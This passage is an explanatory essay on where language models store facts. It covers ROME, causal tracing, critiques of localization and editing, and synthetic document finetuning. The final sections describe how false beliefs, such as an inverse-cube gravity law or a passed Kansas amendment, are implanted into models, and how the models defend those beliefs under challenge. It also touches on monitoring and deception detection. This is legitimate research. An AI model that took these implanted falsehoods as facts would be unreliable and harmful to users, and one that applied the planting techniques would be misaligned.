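# What the debate over where language models store facts means for interpretability and alignment

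## What ROME claimed and why alignment researchers took it up

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing, and the model picks up facts in the process. For example, when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, is given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it continues with "Seattle". That fact is somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model learned. The questions are where exactly it is and whether someone could change it there without affecting the rest.

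Where a language model stores facts matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. An engineer who could find a model's facts could in principle inspect them, correct the false ones and check the repair without having to trust the model's own answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues claimed that facts about a subject are stored in the model's middle layers, and that a small, calculated change to one matrix there will rewrite one of them. Most people call the paper ROME, after its editing method, Rank-One Model Editing.

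A "fact", or factual association, here means only a subject, a relation and an object that a model links, such as "Space Needle", "located in" and "Seattle". The researchers test for one by writing a prompt that expresses the subject and the relation and checking whether the model supplies the object.

The rest needs a rough picture of a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most of its successors. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") processes one token position at a time, without looking at the others. If h(i, l) is the state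 of token i after layer l, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds, then

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The states form a grid, with one state for each token at each layer. The model computes its prediction from the last token's state after the last layer, so what it has learned about the Space Needle has to move from the position of that name to the end of the prompt before the model can predict "Seattle."

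Researchers could already look for information in that grid with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, for example to tell statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Meng and colleagues gave this disconnect from the model's behaviour as a reason to intervene in the computation instead.

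### Causal tracing

Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. ROME uses a form of this called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model loses some of the information about what the sentence is about and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run starts with the same noisy subject, but the researchers restore the saved clean state at one token and one layer, then let the model finish. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the answer depended on. They repeat this for every combination of token and layer.

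Two subtractions turn the runs into measurements. Write P for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\* for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(h) for its probability in the corrupted run with state h restored. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage one clean state undoes.

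The team ran this on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly. According to the appendices to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states near the end of the computation recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since those states are right next to the output. The new finding was a second, earlier site at the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect, even though that state is only one of the few hundred vectors in the grid.

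To find what puts the information into that state, the researchers restored MLP and attention contributions separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect, so they restored runs of ten consecutive layers, about a fifth of the model's depth. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

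A further experiment strengthened the case for the MLPs. The researchers restored a clean state at the last subject token as before, but held all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, which makes sense if they mainly serve as input to later MLPs. States in higher layers kept most of theirs, as expected if the MLPs had already processed the subject by then. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between low and high layers.

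The pattern was fairly robust. It persisted when noise was also added to a token after the subject, and it appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion weights, although the peak layer varied. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models from the research group EleutherAI, early-layer attention at the last subject token had a larger effect than in GPT-2, and the paper says attention weights might play a larger part in storage there. In some sentences, an earlier subject token was decisive instead of the last one, such as "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". In one weak trace, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to infer that a musician played the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt.

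Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis based on these results. Under this hypothesis, each MLP layer in the middle of the model takes an input that encodes a subject and produces an output that carries memorized properties of that subject. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any fact could equivalently be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers.

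Claims like this, that a particular part of a model stores or computes a particular fact or behaviour, are called localization claims. ROME's claim specifies the component (MLP layers) and the token position (the last token of the subject), but it places facts only within a range of layers. The conjecture implies that the exact layer within that range makes no difference.

### Rewriting one association

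Tracing examines states that exist only while the model runs, so it can't show by itself that a fact is stored in the weights. ROME tested this by trying to write a new fact into the weights of a single middle layer.

ROME built on a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that MLP layers work as key-value memories. An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a longer vector, the key k. The second, W, turns the key into the layer's output, the value v = Wk. On this view, the name "Space Needle" produces a characteristic key, and W maps that key to a vector that encodes what the model has learned about the Space Needle.

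Suppose that W came about as the best fit between many keys, collected as the columns of a matrix K, and their values V. Adding one more pair, k\* and v\*, then becomes a textbook problem. Find the new matrix Ŵ that

minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

In words: keep the old answers as nearly as possible, but give exactly the new answer for the new key. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

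The update follows from the least-squares fit, which satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition Ŵk\* = v\* changes this to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update, and the added condition then determines Λ.

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the layer should output for k\* and the value it outputs now. The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which directions ordinary keys occupy, and multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change along the directions they use most. For any other key k, the layer's output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so the output hardly changes if k has little in common with k\*. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

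The researchers then choose the pair. For k\*, they put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the keys recorded at the name's last token. This makes the key depend more on the subject and less on the preceding text. For v\*, they use optimisation to find a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as the same kind of thing. The search leaves the model's weights unchanged, and only the final formula alters them.

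An edited model can simply parrot its new sentence, and the team built a dataset, CounterFact, to catch this. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. The efficacy score is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new, false object a higher probability than the true one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same share on rewordings. The neighbourhood score covers nearby subjects that the edit should leave alone (the Louvre, after someone has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome) and counts how often the true object still wins. Meng and colleagues reported these results for GPT-2 XL, on 7,500 records:

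| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning is further training on the new statement. MEND uses a second network that learns to predict useful weight changes. Every method in the table could make the model favour the false object on the prompt itself. The rivals either failed on rewordings or also shifted the model toward the false object for neighbouring subjects. Only ROME did well on both tests, with a neighbourhood score less than three points below that of the untouched model. These scores compare two probabilities, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would not generate the new object. On an older question-answering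 benchmark, zsRE, ROME was competitive but not the best on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than those from limited fine-tuning.

The examples probably did more for the paper's reputation than the scores. An early version, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), showed GPT-J's responses after an edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given prompts that didn't resemble the sentence used for the edit, the model suggested a train to Rome when asked how to reach the tower from Berlin, and placed the tower across from the Vatican.

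Finally, Meng and colleagues compared the tracing results with edits made at many layers and tokens. The edit worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, inside the band that tracing had picked out. Edits to attention at the late site only made the model regurgitate the new fact without generalizing. The team took this as confirmation that tracing had found the right place, and concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how", an inference that later work disputes.

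### Reception

ROME was linked to alignment from the start, as Kevin Meng, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov held an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. On their project page, Meng and colleagues asked whether one could edit "a model's belief in a specific fact", and they distinguished knowing a fact, which carries over to new contexts, from merely saying it. Alignment researchers worry about systems whose statements don't match their internal states, so a method that seemed to reach the knowledge behind a model's words appealed to them. By the end of 2022, the paper was regarded as one of the most influential in "prosaic" alignment, the part of the field based on the expectation that advanced AI will grow out of present techniques.

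Newcomers to alignment were soon learning about ROME through AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course whose alignment curriculum Richard Ngo compiled. In the version that preceded the February 2023 cohort, the ROME blog post was core reading for the week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Ngo presented it as a demonstration that interpretability can help people modify weights "in semantically meaningful ways". An exercise for the same week described the larger hope that, with enough progress, developers might supervise an AI system's thoughts as well as its behaviour.

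Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, expressed a similar but broader hope. His Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "digital neuroscience" among three ways in which things might go well. People might learn to read, or even rewrite, the digital brains of AI systems. ROME looked like a small working example of the rewriting. Some researchers wanted to move from editing facts, such as the location of the Space Needle, to finding and changing a misaligned goal before anyone deployed the model. Not everyone thought that editing facts would lead that far. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a LessWrong essay, treats model editing as worth pursuing but argues that editing facts alone is not an adequate alignment strategy.

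Four years on, researchers still cite the result as a success. The strongest wording comes from Bau Lab, which is run by a ROME co-author. *Week 0*, the opening lesson of the lab's course from early 2026, states that ROME established that factual knowledge has "a discernible address inside the network". Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) are more careful in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*. They call the work on ROME and its successor MEMIT "strong evidence" that localized interventions can edit at least some forms of knowledge, which leaves open where that knowledge is stored. Their own experiments do not fit the mid-layer picture especially well. When they trained small add-on matrices in one part of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, the model learned new factual associations best in the late layers. This does not refute the mid-layer picture, because learning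 a new fact need not use the same layers as recalling an old one.

Elsewhere, causal tracing has become routine. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes it as "a principled basis" for deciding which layers to edit, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the original traces on Google's Gemma-2-2B and picks layers 3 to 10 from the results. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same three runs to rules instead of single facts. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, treats high values across layers 8 to 17 of the model Qwen3-8B as a sign of "highly localized factual storage". Ten layers is a broad range to call "highly localized", and the paper adds that these weights do not store facts in isolation.

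Teaching has partly moved on from ROME. MAIA, MIT's student alignment group, also covers interpretability in *Week 6* of its summer 2026 programme, but ROME is not in that week's overview. The overview features newer methods such as circuit tracing, along with an argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI.

The original paper claimed less than much of this reception did. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said that they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. ROME changes one fact at a time, though MEMIT, from an overlapping team, later extended the approach to thousands. Each edit also works in only one direction, as people who played with edited models soon found. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not teach it to name the Space Needle when someone asks for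 a Paris landmark, so changing both takes two edits.

The ROME paper also acknowledges two limitations that bear more directly on the hopes for alignment. It did not study other kinds of learned belief, such as logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, let alone anything resembling a goal. It also warns that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new "facts" related to the changed one that have no basis in evidence and are likely to be false.

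## Locating a fact: what tracing and successful edits can show

ROME's case for a storage site combined two inferences. The first is that if restoring the states at some layer during tracing makes the model answer "Seattle" again, that layer should be the place to change the fact. The second is that if editing some layer's weights makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, those weights must have stored the fact. Either inference could fail while the other held, so they need separate tests.

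### From a trace to an edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the model's 28 MLP layers, and used ROME to edit it at nine layers between the first and the last. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to edit at the layers where its own trace is strong.

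The tracing effect here is the share of the lost probability that comes back when the researchers restore five adjacent MLP layers. For the edits they used a rewrite score. If P is the probability of the new, false object, then

rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

so a score of 1 means that the edit made the model certain of the false object.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with strong traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A statistical model using only the edit layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R² = 0.947), and adding the tracing effect raised R² to 0.948. Many facts traced most strongly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in GPT-J,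 but edits inside that range still worked.

The original ROME paper reported that edits work best inside the band of layers that tracing picks out. This seems to conflict with the fact-by-fact result, but both can be true because the ROME paper compared averages. Suppose that edits to every fact work best around layer 6, whatever the individual traces look like. If the traces also peak around layer 6 on average, the two averaged curves will agree. But a fact whose own trace peaks at layer 18 is still best edited at layer 6, so its trace doesn't help in choosing the layer. Only the fact-by-fact comparison tests whether tracing a particular fact helps in editing it.

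ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The R² of 0.947 must therefore come mostly from the contrast between layer 28 and the other layers, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. When most scores are close to 99%, their correlation with tracing results is weak evidence for or against a link between the two.

Hase and colleagues also tested four variants of the editing problem, using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. In several variants, the choice of layer left far more of the variation unexplained. The table shows the method for which tracing helped most in each variant.

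| Goal of the edit | Method | R², layer alone | R², layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | ROME | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Make the true object less likely | Fine-tuning one layer | 0.643 | 0.646 |
| Make the true object more likely | Fine-tuning five layers | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Produce the true object although the subject is noisy | Fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

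Tracing added only about three points even in the last variant, which copies the set-up of causal tracing almost exactly and has little practical use. Paraphrase scores, which are a better sign of a real edit than scores on the edited prompt, show a similarly small gain. For ROME's ordinary task, the edit layer accounted for 27.9% of the variation in these scores, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%.

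These results resolve most of the worry. R² measures the share of the variation that is explained, so it doesn't show how large the variation was, and some of the unexplained part may have been noise. But in many settings there was room for tracing to improve the predictions, and it hardly did. The pattern also held in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE benchmark, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. The last check matters because the pattern could otherwise arise if facts were spread across so many layers that any edit changed part of them. All the tests used short English prompts and models of at most six billion weights.

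Hase and colleagues interpret tracing and editing as measuring different things, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model's states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing experiments show where an intervention best changes the model's output. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also credit tracing with identifying the last subject token as a place to edit.

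### From a successful edit back to storage

The high scores that made the first test difficult are also a problem for the second inference, because an edit that works at nearly every layer can't show which layer held the fact. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism by which an intervention could succeed in the wrong place.

Their argument starts from a finer form of activation patching, which copies only the part of a state that lies along one direction. If h is the current state, h′ the state from another run and v a direction of length one, the patched state is

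h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

They illustrate the problem with a toy network. It multiplies an input number x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then adds these up, weighted by w₂ = (0, 2, 1). The output always equals the input. For x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 0×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. For x′ = 3, the hidden state is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

Only the third coordinate carries information from the input to the output. The first changes with the input but is disconnected from the output because its output weight is zero. The second has a large output weight but is dormant because its value is zero for every input.

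Suppose we now patch from x′ = 3 into x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, whose third coordinate is zero. The two hidden states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of that difference along v has length √2. Adding √2 times v, which is (1, 1, 0), to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), so the output is 0×2 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 3.

That is the output for x′ = 3, even though the third coordinate still holds its old value of 1. The patch moved the difference between the inputs from the disconnected coordinate into the dormant one. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v is where the network represents x.

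In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix in each MLP layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for directions along which a patch from a prompt about one landmark would change the model's answer about another, for example from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower, and found them at many layers. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the null space, and copying the layer's entire activation did almost nothing.

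A rank-one edit can also change the output through a direction b that the old matrix did not use. ROME adds a matrix of the form abᵀ, which shifts the output for a key k by (b·k)a. In the toy network, raising the first output weight from 0 to 2 makes the input 1 produce 3, although the first coordinate did not affect the output before.

Makelov and colleagues constructed interventions along a single direction that closely matched ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL at layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part of these interventions, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also proved a converse, that for each patch along one direction in an MLP, some rank-one edit makes the same change to the layer's output at that token. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new path through a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why ROME works almost everywhere in GPT-J. They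 don't regard this as a defect of the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it does mean that an edit's success shouldn't be treated as evidence that the layer stored the fact.

The close match begins just above layer 18, the layer where ROME's edits generalized best in the original experiments. So the evidence for the mechanism is strongest in layers above the peak of the trace, and edits near the peak may still change something the model already used.

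### The dispute over "illusions"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their group had developed the search method that found the suspect directions. They accept that such directions will be common in MLP layers but consider them a normal part of how networks arrange information.

Their sharpest objection is that the test that removes the null-space part can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third coordinate, the direction (0, 0, 1), is genuine, but part of it lies in the null space of w₂. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the original effect.

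The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the vector to length one. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction using a vector of length one, here (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching from 3 into 1 along that vector gives the state (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output 3, which is the full effect. But removing the null-space part of the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rescaling gives the same vector, so the suspect direction passes too. Either way, the test can't separate the genuine direction from the suspect one in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. Their case has to rest on real models, where MLP layers and attention heads are separate parts with different jobs.

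The reply also criticises the experiments on real facts, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction fitted this way may only return the answer from the other prompt, and they ask for training on many examples and testing on others. This is a good reason to doubt that the directions represent anything general. It weakens the conclusion about editing less, because ROME also fits its new value to one fact at a time and can equally end up using any path that works.

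### Random locations as a control

If edits can work in the wrong place, experimenters should deliberately test some wrong places. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, so their results don't directly concern single facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

They started from an earlier method, inference-time intervention. It trains a linear probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and selects the heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. It then adds a fixed vector to the output of those heads. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, intervening on the 16 selected heads worked far better than intervening on random sets of 16. That looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

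Wang and Veitch suspected that the fixed vector was a poor edit for the random heads. The method computes the vector from the same activations it uses to select the heads, so both steps favour the same heads. They replaced the vector with an edit trained to make truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely, and let it write only to the heads being tested. Their benchmark for full fine-tuning was the same training with no restriction on heads. The 16 selected heads now matched that benchmark, and 16 random heads often did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the benchmark on their own, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

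Each single-head edit could write only to its own head, but its strength at each token depended on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. An edit that also read only from its own head might do worse. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. Still, their advantage in free-form answers disappeared once the random heads got an equally good edit, which shows how a weak edit can make one location look special.

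### Tracing in 2026

Newer studies support the general region that ROME identified more than they support an exact layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, traced three wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a sentence calling it the most iconic structure in the city. Traces for two wordings about the Space Needle peaked at layers 18 and 14. These are only a few hand-picked prompts, and their peaks fall in a similar part of the model. ROME's own hypothesis allowed for a range of layers, so the variation is mainly evidence against inferring an exact layer from a single trace.

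One of their edits also fits the idea of a new path. Before the edit, words connected with South Africa did not appear among the model's top ten candidates for Elon Musk's birthplace until layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The model reached the new answer much earlier than the old one, as if it no longer went through the usual steps. This is a single example, but others could easily run the same check on thousands of edits.

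The best new evidence in ROME's favour comes from masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in stages and can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-style models predict one token after another. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two diffusion models and two comparable GPT-style ones. All four showed the early site in the MLPs at the last subject token. The effect was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models, even among facts that both kinds of model gave with similar confidence. One diffusion model, Dream, began as a copy of a GPT-style model, so it may have inherited the site. The other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch, so it is stronger evidence.

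Park and Jo supplemented tracing with knockouts, which disable a component to see whether recall suffers, and with a gradient-based method. Both pointed to the same layers as tracing. The knockouts add evidence because they test whether the intact model needs a component, whereas a restoration shows that a clean state can help a damaged run. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the last subject token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edit performance.

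Other editing papers from 2026, such as *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, still choose their layers by tracing. This probably does little harm to the edits, since edits work at so many layers. For the same reason, a successful edit at a layer chosen by tracing doesn't confirm the trace.

### What a localization claim should state and test

"Localized" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is localized at a place if an edit there can change it, and Wang and Veitch point out that every successful edit establishes this trivially. In the strongest sense, the place is the only one that matters, or is at least necessary for the behaviour. A useful claim specifies the sense, the component, the token position, the range of layers and the kinds of prompt it covers, so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

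The right test depends on the claim. To test whether certain states carry a fact, researchers should trace many facts in several wordings and report how much the peaks vary, not only the average. To test whether the model needs certain layers to recall the fact, they should disable those layers and check that recall suffers more than unrelated abilities. To test whether a place is the best one to edit, they should make equally well-optimised edits at other places, including random ones, and compare the results fact by fact. If the claim is about a single direction, that direction has to work on examples not used to find it. Makelov and colleagues also recommend looking for directions in the running sum between layers, because an MLP's internal activations leave so much room for paths the model doesn't normally use.

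By these standards, there is good evidence that the MLPs at the last subject token are one place where models recall facts. There is much less evidence that the weights of particular layers store a particular fact. Knockouts can show that recall depends on a range of layers, but the model uses those layers to recall many facts. To show that certain weights store one fact, researchers would have to show that removing them makes the model lose that fact but keep related ones, and that removing comparable weights elsewhere doesn't have the same effect.

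Monitoring requires localization in the strongest sense. A developer who hopes to check a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads has to know that truthfulness can't change without a visible change in those heads. In Alpaca-7B, training could change it through any of several other heads that had not stood out in the probe rankings.

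## Correcting a belief: targeted edits compared with further training

An edit can be useful even if it isn't made where the fact is stored, but it must change what the model believes, not only how it completes one sentence. Tests of ROME on GPT-2 in 2022 gave early reasons to doubt that edits do this.

After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model followed the edit only when the prompt contained the tower's name, and it still mentioned the tower in response to some prompts about Paris. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model then answered "English" when a prompt named her, but "French" when a prompt described her through one of her films. An edit to what cheese is made from changed the model's answers for some individual cheeses but not for "fromage".

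These were a few hand-picked prompts on a small model, but the pattern is what we would expect from ROME's design. The method writes a new value for the key that the subject's name produces, and a description of the same person produces a different key. Tests like ROME's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores don't detect this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that editing papers have traditionally relied on such tests. None of them requires the model to work out what follows from the new fact, although newer benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits do.

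### Which other facts should change?

It is often unclear what should follow from an edit. The instruction "Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome", for example, doesn't specify whether Paris still has a famous tower, or whether Gustave Eiffel's company worked in Italy or someone moved the tower later.

Philosophers have studied the general problem of belief revision for decades, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing inherits its difficulties. Suppose someone edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, so there is no agreed probability that the edited model should assign to Obama being American. With larger changes, it is even harder to decide what else the model should believe. If it is edited to believe that the moon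 is made of cheese, should it also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock? An edit also comes without a source or evidence, which a person would use to decide how much else to reconsider.

Even when an edit's consequences are clear in principle, they depend on what else the model believes. A strange answer may come from a failed edit or from a sensible inference based on another belief that nobody checked. To remove this ambiguity, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world, built from the public database Wikidata, in which some properties make others more likely. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is more likely to be an architect. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates by the rules of probability, to the same sentences and used it to calculate the exact probability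 that each related statement should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

Underspecification therefore excuses only some failures. Even without a theory of possible worlds, it is clear that Darrieux has the same mother tongue whether a prompt names her or describes her.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have editable beliefs. A model trained on text by many authors may simulate different speakers in different contexts, and an edit may affect only some of those speakers. Training a model to predict text also doesn't obviously teach it to revise its beliefs, so a few more training steps on one sentence may not produce anything like a rational update. However, later training for truthful and consistent answers may give a model something closer to beliefs of its own.

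### Writing a world instead of a sentence

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) further trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT. The paper measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training.

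SDF starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, so its writer settles many questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the writer can specify whether a year still has the same length. Another language model then generates types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, generates ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents.

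The team generated 40,000 documents for each fact, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mix. The training adjusted small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Each document had about 500 tokens, so the training data contained about 20 million tokens on each invented fact. For prompting, the team had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, and kept the most effective one.

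They tested 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane, which seals its cracks |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

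#### Using the fact

The tests of generality asked models to complete practical tasks, reason about consequences and make rough numerical estimates. One egregious claim was that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F. In one test, Slocum and colleagues asked models to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which requires considering how long ovens last and therefore how hot they run. The SDF model based its estimate on 450°F. A high estimate alone would not have counted as belief in the false fact, because the judge, another language model, was told to require evidence of the specific false claims.

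The prompted and SDF models used most of the implanted facts in such tasks, with egregious facts the main exception, but the AlphaEdit models mostly didn't. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, for instance, the SDF model based its plan on an invented psychological effect it had learned about in training, and included the fictional researcher who discovered it.

#### Holding on to it under pressure

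Prompting was less effective than SDF once the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while SDF models usually kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. One SDF model kept asserting that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, though they had rejected it.

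Longer reasoning didn't help the models detect the problem. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and found that it changed its position during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. A model trained to question its own beliefs might do better.

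SDF was much less reliable for egregious facts. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When models had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds, neither prompting nor SDF produced much belief in the egregious facts. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

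Authoritative-looking contrary evidence also weakened SDF beliefs of every grade. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the models often accepted it. But a search result with the false account swayed the model without SDF about as easily, so the effect may reflect trust in search results more than shallow beliefs.

The SDF models might still have been playing a role. To test this, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that the false fact was true, then put both models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the false fact far more often than the SDF model did. This is decent evidence against simple pretence, but it doesn't rule out that the belief holds only in some contexts, a concern that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises about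 SDF.

#### What the probes found

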